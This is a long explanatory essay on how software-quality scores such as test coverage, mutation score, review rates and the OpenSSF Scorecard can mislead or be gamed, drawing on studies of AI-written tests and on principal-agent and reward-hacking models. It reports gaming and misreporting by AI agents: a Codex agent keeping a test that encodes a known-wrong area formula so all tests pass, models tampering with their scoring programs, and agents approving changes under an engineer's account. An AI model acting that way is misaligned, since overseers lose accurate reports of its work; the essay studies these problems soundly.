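Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined how well coverage predicts fault detection in five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They drew random subsets of the developers' tests, 1,000 for each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on) and 31,000 in all. For each subset, they measured three kinds of coverage and the share of mutants (copies of the program with a small artificial fault) that it detected.

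Inozemtseva and Holmes found that test-suite subsets with higher coverage detected more mutants (faults deliberately added to the code), with a moderate to high correlation. But larger subsets also tend to have higher coverage. Among subsets of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than line-by-line coverage. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a post about the study on the blog It Will Never Work in Theory, attributes most of coverage's predictive value to the number of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but "should not be used as a quality target".

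The relevant correlation depends on the decision. Someone comparing a project at 30% coverage with one at 80% doesn't need to hold the number of tests fixed, because the second project probably does have more tests and catch more faults. A company that pays for coverage needs to know whether coverage predicts fault detection beyond the effect of the extra tests that usually come with it, and in this study it added little. The study also didn't involve a coverage target. It drew its subsets from tests developers had already written, so the correlation could be even weaker where people write tests to raise coverage.

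Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because tests cannot catch a fault in code they never run. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the tests that come with ten widely used AI agent programs, which are ordinary software wrapped around a language model. They concentrated on the code that handles the model's output. On average, the projects' tests ran 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in this code, and killed 33.6% of the mutants. Xiong and colleagues then built a test generator for such code, which found 122 faults in the programs, 88 of them previously unknown.

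In their figures, line coverage and mutation score correlate at about 0.97 across the ten programs, largely because coverage ranges from 5% to 93%. Programs with similar coverage can still have very different mutation scores. Aider, OpenHands and OpenClaw all have line coverage between 53% and 57% in this part of their code, but their mutation scores are 35%, 42% and 53%. Coverage is least reliable for separating releases that are close together, which is what a pass mark has to do.

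### Tests written by AI coding agents

AI coding agents can now write hundreds of tests in minutes. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new ones. They then replaced every function body with a stub that does nothing and counted the tests that still passed.

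| Test author | Line coverage | Mutation score | Vacuous tests | Lines covered per test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 92.6% | 81.8% | 13.5% | 2.2 |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 91.3% | 77.6% | 12.3% | 3.7 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 87.3% | 72.4% | 8.1% | 11.6 |
| Human developers | 76.2% | 62.5% | 10.7% | 8.5 |

The agents' tests had higher coverage and higher mutation scores than the human tests, so most of the extra coverage came with real checking. The gap between the two measures was similar, at 11 to 15 points for the agents and 14 for the humans. About one in ten tests was vacuous among both the agents' and the humans' tests, even though the agents were instructed not to write tests that assert nothing.

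The agents' lead shrank as projects grew. On the 60 largest projects, Codex had slightly higher line coverage than the human developers (75.5% against 73.0%) but a slightly lower mutation score (54.6% against 56.6%). These differences are small enough to be noise, but judging by coverage alone would have favoured Codex's tests, which caught fewer mutants.

The bigger effect on a composite score may come from the time saved. Codex took about two minutes per project. In the earlier example, a team that started at 60 on every component spent an hour on each point of coverage and needed 28 hours to pass. If an agent raises C to 90 with almost no effort from the team, the team needs only 5.3 hours of extra reviewing to reach 80, and it still does no security work.

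*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, held agents to a harder standard in 90 test-writing tasks. In each task, the agent's tests had to pass on the working program, fail after the researchers disabled the relevant code, and include every case that an expert had listed as essential. The best result was 44%, from GPT-5.4, which is now several releases old.

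One of GPT-5.4's failures involved a function that processes incoming email. The researchers replaced the function's body with `return 0`, and the model's test still passed. The test used messages that the program had already seen, for which the correct behaviour is to do nothing. It asserted that the function returned 0, made no calls to the mail server and left two messages in the mailbox, all of which were still true when the function did nothing. The experts' test used unread messages and asserted that the function marked them as read, so it failed on the disabled code. Raghavendra and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in the top models' failures, where the tests ran the right code but made weak assertions.

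The benchmark did not compare the agents' tests with ordinary human ones, so the 44% pass rate does not show that the agents' tests were worse. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) made that comparison and found no disadvantage for Claude's tests. Leith sampled 298 tests from a program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written over several weeks, and 350 each from Django and Pandas, two mature projects whose tests are mainly by people. For each test, he undid the program change that had been added with it and checked whether the test then failed. 96.6% of Claude's tests failed, compared with 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of Pandas's.

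Those percentages somewhat overstate the quality of all three projects' tests. When a change added a function, undoing the change leaves the test with nothing to call, so the test fails however weak its assertions are. The figures were lower but still similar when Leith created mutants by altering the lines that each change had touched. Claude's tests killed 53% of the mutants, Django's 48% and Pandas's 45%.

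Leith also had AI agents look for design flaws, then confirmed the most serious ones by hand. There were six in Claude's tests, five in Django's and one in Pandas's. One of Claude's tests was meant to show that a search tries an exact match first. The test data contained only one item, which every search method would find, so the test still passed after Leith removed the exact-match step. One of the Django tests included a check for a warning, but the check could never take effect because another error always interrupted it first.

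The main comparison uses a single AI-written program, which Leith had developed himself with Claude. But Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, also found that agents' tests are useful, across 18 models. They planted 1,962 mutants in code that agents had repaired. The tests the agents added caught 68.1% of these, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's grading tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 mutants that the grading tests missed.

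The evidence suggests that recent agents write tests that are on average about as good as typical human tests, and sometimes better. High coverage overstates how many bugs either kind would catch.

### Weak tests and deliberate gaming

These studies show weak testing, but they do not show that anyone was trying to inflate a coverage score. A vacuous test looks the same whether its author wanted to raise the score, ran out of time, misunderstood the program or only meant to check for crashes. Pasternak and colleagues gave their agents no coverage target, and the records of 675 Codex runs showed no attempt to measure coverage in 56% of them. The agents in the experiment by Goel and colleagues had even less to gain from inflating coverage, because the benchmark discards their changes to test files before grading.

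In 75 of the 675 Codex runs, the agent kept a test whose expected result was unsound, in some cases after recognising the problem. One library calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². The agent noted the error in its reasoning, then wrote a test requiring an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, where the correct answer is 4π. Its instructions required every test to pass and prohibited changes to the program, so a test with the right answer would have broken the rules. The agent could have left the area out of its tests and reported the error. Its choice seems to be a response to the requirement that every test pass, and probably had little to do with coverage.

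To measure how much gaming a coverage target causes, researchers would need to compare tests written with and without one, ideally with something at stake. A smaller experiment by Pasternak and colleagues provides part of that evidence. On 41 projects, they told Codex to measure coverage, write meaningful tests for important uncovered code, and work out expected results independently instead of copying the program's output. Line coverage rose from 92.2% to 96.4% and the mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%, while the share of vacuous tests barely changed. So attention to coverage need not make tests worse, at least when the instructions also ask for real checks and no release depends on the number.

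When a release does depend on the coverage number, an agent's behavior may vary greatly with the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. These rates are averages over 25 scenarios with several kinds of cheating, so they don't measure how often any model would pad its tests. But the differences make it risky to assume that findings about one model's tests apply to another's.

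### Mutation score as a replacement for coverage

If C were a mutation score, tests without assertions would add almost nothing to it. There is also some evidence that tests which kill more mutants catch more real faults. Hill cites a study by Just and colleagues of 357 real faults in five programs, which found this correlation even after controlling for coverage. Common kinds of mutant resembled 73% of the faults closely enough that tests which killed the mutants tended to catch the faults too. For 17% of the faults, no mutant was similar enough.

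Leith is more cautious. He cites work by Papadakis and colleagues in which the correlation became weak among test sets of the same size, and concludes that a higher score is usually a better sign than a lower one, but that nobody has established what any particular score means. The tests for one of the main packages in Django, a mature and widely used project, killed only 58% of mutants, so a company that switched from coverage to mutation score would have to reconsider its pass mark. With the average human-written tests in the data from Pasternak and colleagues, the switch would lower C by 13.7 points and the index by 5.5, with no change to the software or its tests.

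Mutation testing is also slow, because the tool reruns tests for each mutant. Hill's program took 5 minutes and 46 seconds for 143 mutants, or about 2.4 seconds each. At that speed, testing the 30,779 mutants that Inozemtseva and Holmes generated for one of their programs would take more than 20 hours.

Testing only a sample of mutants takes less computation but makes the score less certain. Pasternak and colleagues used at most 120 mutants per project. Suppose a company sampled 120 mutants and required a mutation score of at least 80. A release whose true score is 76 would have about an 18% chance of reaching 80 by luck, and more than a 60% chance if the team could draw five samples and report the best. Reusing the same sample would prevent this, but the team could then write tests aimed only at those 120 mutants. It would be safer for someone outside the team to draw one new sample for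 each release.

*Equivalent mutants* cause a different problem: no test can kill them, because they are changes that make no difference to what the program does. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one and stops when the count equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" has no effect, because the count always reaches 10 before it can exceed 10. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so somebody has to inspect the surviving mutants and decide which ones to leave out.

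Deciding which surviving mutants count as equivalent can change the score a lot. If a team's tests kill 70 of 100 mutants, the score is 70%. If the team declares 13 of the 30 survivors equivalent, the score becomes 70 out of 87, or 80.5%, without adding a test. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated every mutant that the developers' complete set of tests missed as equivalent, which came to between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants, depending on the program. This was a reasonable shortcut for comparing subsets of the tests, but if it were used to score releases, every team would get 100%.

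A team can also raise the score by rearranging the program. Hill studied a verifier, a program that checks packages of evidence behind claims about AI agents and rejects any with errors. His tool deleted the verifier's rejection statements one at a time and checked whether any test failed. He showed that moving four rejections into one shared function raised the score without any change to the tests, because four separate deletions became one that was easy to catch. He later made the tool stop if the number of rejection statements differed from the number he had declared.

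### A false score of 119 out of 119

In Hill's first measurement, the tests caught 37 of 112 deletions, or 33%. He then fixed four faults in the verifier, adding seven rejection statements, and measured again. This time the tool's output listed all 119 deletions as caught.

The correct figure was 39. Two tests were already failing before the tool deleted anything, because one of the fixes had made them out of date. The tool counted any test failure as a caught mutant, so it recorded a catch every time. The error would have added 27 points to the invented index, enough to lift a release from 60 to well above the pass mark.

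Hill made this mistake and reported it himself, but someone could deliberately get a perfect score the same way, by leaving a single broken test in place. To prevent this, Hill added a check that stops the run from starting unless every test passes on the unchanged program. PIT, a common mutation tool for Java, does the same by default.

He then wrote 75 new tests, one for each deletion that had gone unnoticed in the first measurement, and the score rose to 112 out of 119. After further work it reached 143 out of 143, this time correctly. Soon after, an outside auditor showed that the same version of the verifier would accept a package in which one file was only a link to a file elsewhere on the computer. The verifier had no statement that rejected such links, so the mutation tool had nothing to delete.

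## How completed reviews and security checks can lack substance

A review-completion rate, such as R in the invented index, is the share of changes that have an approval on record, whether or not anyone read them. On GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code, someone proposes a change as a *pull request*, a colleague approves it, and someone merges it into the program. The approval record contains an account name, the version of the change, the decision and the time.

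### A company where R was 100

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined these records at Bashi AI, a London startup whose three engineers include Manji, the technical lead. The company was preparing for an audit and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team and its AI agents merged 263 changes into the main version of the program. All 263 had an approval from an account other than the author's, so R would be 100. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Markers on 57 of those 71 changes showed that an agent had also helped write them.

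Sometimes the agent only passed on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which, so it's unclear how many of the 71 approvals lacked a human decision. If an auditor accepted only the other 192, R would drop to 73 and the index would lose 8.1 points.

Agents also did some of the work behind the 192. One engineer had agents read each change, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. This engineer gave 3 out of 5 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line. On 14 October, an engineer approved eight related changes, totalling 1,325 changed lines, within ten minutes. Each had a written review of 459 to 870 characters. A long comment used to be some evidence of attention, but it is much weaker evidence when an agent can draft it.

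R also counts a conditional approval as a full approval. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that the team fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both went into the program without the fix.

Both of Manji's colleagues said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as boundary values or real data. One of them found a test that had passed the automated run but failed three out of five times on the engineer's own computer. That review counts the same in R as approving unchanged code a second time, which the same engineer described as "close to zero effort".

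### Do reviewers pay less attention to AI-written code?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that people scrutinise AI-written changes less as they get used to them. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes on GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
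| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median time from proposal to review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. That interval includes time when nobody was looking at the change, so it does not measure how long anyone spent reading.

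Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. But the rise in approvals could itself explain almost all of the fall in comments, since a review that approves a change probably contains fewer comments than one that questions it. If approvals had no comments and other reviews averaged 1.4, the rise in approvals alone would cut the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81.

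The code may also have improved, but Yu and colleagues could not measure this. They found that the changes were not getting smaller. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. However, in 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts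 as the author.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects. They found no recorded review for 61.4%, reviews only by other agents for 22.7%, and some human participation for 15.9%. In projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, people took part about equally often (30.1% and 30.8%, respectively). The figures for human participation could be too low, because someone may have read a change without commenting, but they could also overstate the scrutiny, because a comment of "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as human review. Duma and colleagues tried to separate such remarks from substantive ones, but the people labelling the comments disagreed too often.

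Other evidence suggests that reviewers take extra care with AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-written change when they remained unsure about it, though they may behave differently at work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found similar review times for agent-written and human-written changes, but projects accepted 83.8% of the former and 91.0% of the latter.

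Some of those changes were rejected because they were too big. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises several later studies in which projects merged larger agent-written changes less often. Keeping changes small is usually good practice, but it can also raise R, which counts every change equally. If a second engineer has approved eight of ten changes, R is 80. If the team had split each of those eight in two, R would be 16 out of 18, or 89, and the index would be 2.7 points higher, even though the release would contain the same unreviewed code.

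These studies show that a review rate depends heavily on what the person computing it counts as a review. They don't establish how well people review AI-written code, because none of them planted faults in the changes to see how many the reviewers caught, the equivalent of mutation testing.

### How the OpenSSF Scorecard computes its score

The OpenSSF Scorecard is a widely used weighted security score. According to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group under the Linux Foundation, launched the tool in November 2020 to reduce the manual work of judging a software package's security. OpenSSF now uses it to scan a million open-source projects every week and publishes the results.

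The tool runs 18 established checks and an experimental one. Each gives a score from 0 to 10 and has a weight that depends on its risk level:

| Risk level | Weight | What the checks look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 10 | No dangerous patterns in automated workflows |
| High | 7.5 | Code review; branch protection; active maintenance; signed releases; a tool that updates dependencies; limited permissions for automated jobs; no compiled files among the source code; no unfixed known vulnerabilities |
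| Medium | 5 | Fuzzing (testing with unexpected input); automated code analysis; fixed versions of dependencies; official packages; a security policy |
| Low | 2.5 | Automated tests before merging; a best-practices badge; contributors from several organisations; a licence |

The aggregate is a weighted average:

aggregate = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

The weights of the 18 checks add up to 105, so a project with no code review and full marks on everything else scores 9.3. For a smaller example, take an invented project and only five of the checks:

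| Check | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous workflows | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Code review | 7.5 | 10 | 75 |
| Branch protection | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuzzing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Automated tests | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 32.5 | | 200 |

The aggregate is 200 / 32.5, or 6.2.

A check returns −1 instead of a score when the tool cannot find conclusive evidence or runs into an error, and the tool then leaves that check out of both sums. In the example, a −1 for branch protection would raise the aggregate from 6.2 to 200 / 25, or 8.0, although the project would be no better protected.

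The rule is reasonable because a project that has never published a release, for instance, has had no chance to sign one. But owners can sometimes influence which checks return −1. Elder, Klevans and colleagues explain in *Aggregating Security Measures from the Dependency Tree* that if owners block public access to their branch-protection settings, an outside scan returns −1 for that check. This raises the aggregate score of any project that would have scored below its average on the check. With all 18 checks, the gain is smaller. For example, a project with an aggregate of 5.0 and a zero for branch protection would rise to 5.4.

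Missing results are common. Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security*, ran the tool on 5,937 research software projects and 2,575 Apache Software Foundation projects. The median share of checks that returned −1 was 22% for the research projects and 28% for the Apache projects. Two projects with the same aggregate score may therefore have been scored on quite different checks.

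OpenSSF warns that an aggregate score shows "nothing about what individual behaviors a repository is or is not doing", and suggests that users who need a particular behaviour check for it directly.

### Three checks and what satisfies them

The code-review check covers roughly the last 30 changes. According to OpenSSF's 2024 documentation, a change counts as reviewed if it has an approval on GitHub, or if the person who merged it is not the person who committed it. Two developers who merge each other's work without reading it would therefore score 10 out of 10. Reviews by AI tools do not count, but the check would not detect that the agent gave the approvals at Bashi AI, because GitHub attributed them to Manji. OpenSSF also acknowledges that the second reviewer may be the author using another account.

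The same check deducts seven points for one unreviewed human change and all ten for two or more. A project that carefully reviews 28 of its last 30 changes therefore scores 0, while one that approves all 30 without reading them scores 10.

Branch protection is a set of GitHub settings that restrict changes to the main version of a program. A project gets 3 points for preventing deletion of that version and overwriting of its history, and 6 if it also requires one approval. The score rises to 8 if at least one automated check must also pass, and to 9 if changes need two approvals and the consent of designated code owners. To get 10, the rules must also apply to administrators, and new edits must cancel earlier approvals.

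Outsiders cannot see some of these settings unless the project uses GitHub's repository rules. When the tool runs without administrator access, it scores the project as if all the administrator-only requirements were in place. It can therefore miss an exemption that lets administrators bypass the other requirements. In the first ten weeks at Bashi AI, when administrators could merge without approval, 264 of 391 merges had no prior approval from a second account. Strict settings can also be turned off briefly. On 29 September, a script there set required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the setting ten seconds later, which a weekly scan would almost certainly miss.

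The third check is for *continuous integration* (CI), which here means running tests automatically before anyone merges a change. The tool searches the records of about 30 recent changes for the names of CI systems, and a name containing "test" is enough. A job called "test" that only prints a line of text would apparently pass. At Bashi AI, the required job was called "test". It ran the tests itself until 7 October, and after that it took a few seconds to confirm the results of other jobs. This was sensible, but nobody could tell from the name that the job wasn't empty. Even real tests may catch few faults, as mutation testing often shows.

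The maintenance check has a similar weakness. Under the formula used in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues, 2026), a project needs only thirteen changes in 90 days to get full marks, and all thirteen could be spelling corrections.

### Higher scores and more reported vulnerabilities

In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) found that packages with higher aggregate Scorecard scores had more reported vulnerabilities, contrary to the researchers' expectation. They studied 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python software. A typical package had about two reported vulnerabilities, and each extra point on the aggregate score was associated with 0.5 more. The relationship was statistically significant but weak, with the score accounting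 for 4% of the variation (R² = 0.04).

They also built four models that predicted the number of vulnerabilities from the individual checks. The best explained 12% of the variation, and the worst did slightly worse than guessing the average for every package. The most useful predictors included maintenance, code review, branch protection and having a security policy. Zahan and colleagues conclude that adopting these practices will improve security, but this doesn't follow. A check can be a useful predictor because packages that score well on it have more vulnerabilities, and even if they had fewer, that would not prove that the practice prevented them.

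Popularity is one possible explanation for the main result, since the regression did not control for it. The packages in the sample averaged 72 million downloads over twelve months, and more users means more people who might find and report a fault. Popular projects also tend to have enough contributors to review each other's work, which raises their score.

Good practice also uncovers faults, so a project that uses fuzzing and tells outsiders how to report problems will probably have more reports than a neglected project with the same number of faults. Zahan and colleagues cite a study of OpenMRS, a medical records system, in which researchers found 1,047 vulnerabilities when the public databases listed 11. With so many faults unreported, a count of reports may depend more on how hard people looked than on how many faults there were.

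The score itself may also not measure what it is supposed to. At the time, a repository with no automated workflows got 10 on the dangerous-workflow check, which has the largest weight. The tool now appears to return −1 for such a repository. If the invented project had no workflows and ran its tests elsewhere, this change would lower its aggregate from 6.2 to 4.4.

The choice of packages also limits what the study can show, because Zahan and colleagues included only those with at least one reported vulnerability, about one in 400 of the packages with Scorecard data. Any packages that good practice kept free of vulnerabilities would be missing from the sample. Scorecard also measures recent activity, while the vulnerability reports had built up over years, so some maintainers may have adopted a security policy because of an earlier vulnerability.

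Elder and colleagues avoided the selection problem by including packages without known vulnerabilities. Across 27,951 Go packages, higher scores for code review, fuzzing, maintenance and security policy were associated with more vulnerabilities, and higher scores for branch protection with fewer. The differences were tiny. An increase from 0 to 10 was associated with 0.13 more vulnerabilities for fuzzing and 0.03 more for code review. The branch-protection result is less certain because its printed standard error is too large for the significance reported.

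They explain the positive relations by saying that careful projects find more faults. This explanation fits their data less well than the 2022 study's, because they counted vulnerabilities in each package's current version and in its dependencies. A careful project should have fixed many of the faults it found in its own code. It seems at least as likely that bigger, busier projects both score higher and depend on more outside code, though they did not test this in the regression.

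Dudhaiya, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AgOSS*, found no association between Scorecard results and the number or density of vulnerabilities in 66 projects, mostly agricultural software. The score mainly tracked a project's size and maturity, especially its number of contributors. But with 66 projects, a correlation must be about 0.24 to reach statistical significance, so the study could have missed one as small as the 0.2 found in the 2022 study.

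## Why effort leaves whatever the index does not score

The invented index does not measure backups, so an hour spent testing them does not raise it, while an hour spent writing tests or reviewing changes does. If the team's bonus depends on the index, engineers will probably spend the hour on tests or reviews instead of backups.

### The multitask model

The standard account of this problem is *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991). In their model, an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) to do a job with several tasks. The employer cannot watch the work and sees only measures of the results, which are good for some tasks and poor or missing for others. The worker's time and energy are limited, so doing more of one task makes the others harder to do. A bonus for a measurable task therefore increases the worker's effort on that task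 and draws effort away from the rest.

The second effect can do more harm than the first does good. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Holmström's work gives the example of teachers who might spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking if their pay depends on their pupils' test scores. An employer may do better to weaken the bonus or pay a fixed salary, even with an accurate measure of one task. Holmström and Milgrom offer this as an explanation of why employers often pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

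VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes another remedy from the same paper, which is to split the job between people. One teacher could earn a bonus for mathematics scores while another, on a fixed salary, teaches what the tests don't measure. The software company could assign backups to engineers whose pay does not depend on the index.

Fixed pay works only if people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The argument for it also assumes that the tasks compete for the same time. If doing one task makes another easier, a bonus for the first helps both.

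### An omitted attribute under full optimisation

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show how far this neglect can go when an optimiser pursues only its score. Their optimiser is an AI system with an incomplete objective, but the proof would work equally well for a team of people.

A person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. The optimiser's score (the proxy) depends on only J of them, where J is less than L, and rises with each of the J. All the attributes share a limit, such as a fixed amount of time, so giving up a little of any one allows a little more of any other. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The paper's first theorem is that if the optimiser settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value.

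In the final state, the quality of the backups must be at its minimum. If it were any higher, the optimiser could cut it slightly and use the time saved to raise test coverage. That would increase the score, so the state would not be final. The argument does not depend on how much the person cares about backups.

The theorem does not imply that the final state is bad, because the lowest value of an omitted attribute might be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. Roughly, increasing any attribute must eventually take away more value than it adds, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to cause that much harm.

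Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only the first two. For example, if the lowest possible value of each attribute is zero and the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the true value starts at 16. As the system moves resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, the true value rises to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so someone watching only the proxy would not know when to stop.

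Unlike this optimiser, most engineers care somewhat about backups whether or not the index scores them. A pass mark also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, because a team that has already reached 80 gains nothing by cutting backups further. The theorem therefore applies better to a bonus that grows with every point than to a yes-or-no approval.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes can help. The first is to require the optimiser to leave the omitted attributes as they were. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the scored attributes correctly. Enforcing this requirement means noticing changes in attributes that nobody measures, which they acknowledge is hard. The second is to keep updating the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the current margin. This produces real gains as long as the optimiser wastes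 nothing and moves slowly compared with the updates.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, deal with agents that care partly about the score and partly about the true goal. They too write about AI systems, and describe their model as a version of Holmström and Milgrom's. Quality has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The symbols are:

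- e_i is the effort that goes into dimension i, with a fixed total across all dimensions.
- q_i = g_i(e_i) is the resulting quality, where each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before.
- w_i is the true weight of dimension i, meaning how much the principal values it.
- r_i is its weight in the score, if the score includes it.
- λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, is how far the score drives the agent's behaviour. At 0 the agent would ignore the score, and at 1 it would care about nothing else.

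The agent behaves as if the weight of a scored dimension were λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i, and that of an unscored one (1 − λ)w_i. Dividing by the true weight gives the distortion index:

D_i = λ(r_i / w_i) + (1 − λ) for a scored dimension

D_i = 1 − λ for an unscored dimension

Every unscored dimension has the same D, which is lower than that of any scored dimension. Wang and Huang prove that unscored dimensions get less effort than they would under the best allocation, and that this lowers the true value.

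The invented software index gives testing a weight of 0.4 and reviews and security 0.3 each. Suppose it does not score recovery from failures, which includes working backups, and that recovery matters twice as much as each of the other dimensions. Let λ be 0.6 and quality be the square root of effort. Each dimension's share of effort is then proportional to the square of its weight.

| Dimension | True weight | Score weight | Weight the team acts on | D | Best share of effort | Actual share |
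| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Reviews | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| Security | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| Recovery | 0.4 | none | 0.16 | 0.4 | 57.1% | 9.7% |

Effort on recovery falls from 57% of the total to about 10%. Compared with the best allocation, the score is 46% higher and the true value is 15% lower. All the work behind the higher score is real, and nobody has written an empty test or approved a change without reading it.

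The loss depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Effort on recovery | Change in score | Change in true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 57% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 31% | +28% | −4% |
| 0.6 | 10% | +46% | −15% |
| 1 | 0 | +54% | −35% |

Moderate pressure does little harm here, because small shifts away from the best allocation hardly affect the total. Going from 0.6 to 1 adds only another 8 points to the score and reduces true value by another 21. A company that doubles a bonus because the first one raised the score may therefore get mostly harm from the increase.

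D shows how much attention a dimension gets relative to what it deserves. In this example, the effort on each dimension is its best level multiplied by D² and by a common factor of 1.06, so recovery gets 17% of the effort it should. Wang and Huang also state that a dimension with a higher D gets more effort than one with a lower D, but this is guaranteed only when the true weights are equal. With λ at 0.6, an unscored dimension with a true weight of 0.5 has a D of 0.4, and the agent acts on a weight of 0.20. A scored dimension with a true weight of 0.1 and a score weight of 0.2 has a D of 1.6, and the agent acts on a weight of 0.16. The unscored dimension therefore gets more effort despite its lower D, though still far less than it should.

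Using the index also requires numbers that may be hard to get. The score weights are in the formula, and researchers can often calculate them for an AI system's reward model (the program that scores its outputs in training). The true weights are a matter of judgement, and the ten developers who weighted the Dependency Confidence Index disagreed about the weight of security by a factor of eleven. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation, but a company could do this only if it had observed the team when nothing depended on the score. The index is probably more useful for deciding what to inspect first than for predicting the size of a loss.

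### Do bigger systems leave more out?

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents get more tools, such as web browsers and databases. With T tools, an agent's work has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, one for each tool and one for each interacting pair, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If a fifth of pairs interact, 10 tools give 19 dimensions and 100 tools give 1,090. An evaluation team that can cover two dimensions per tool would cover all 19 dimensions with 10 tools, but only 18% of the 1,090 with 100 tools.

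The arithmetic is right if one accepts the assumptions, but it doesn't support Wang and Huang's conclusion that the distortion also grows without bound. Most of the thousand dimensions might matter very little, and an evaluation that covers the most important 18% could miss less of the total value than one that covers half of a short list and omits backups.

The loss in their model is also relative to an agent that already divides a fixed amount of effort perfectly, so a score can only make things worse. A real team might be working slowly before anyone introduces a score, and the score could increase its total effort. In the worked example, a 37% increase would restore the true value to its best level despite the distorted allocation. Recovery would still get less than a quarter of the effort it should, so the company would have a better product on average but remain badly exposed to a storage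 fault.

### When a weighted score can reward real work

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, are more hopeful about scores. They separate what people do from what the evaluator sees. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and each component of the score depends on a mixture of them:

F_i = f_i(α_1i x_1 + α_2i x_2 + … )

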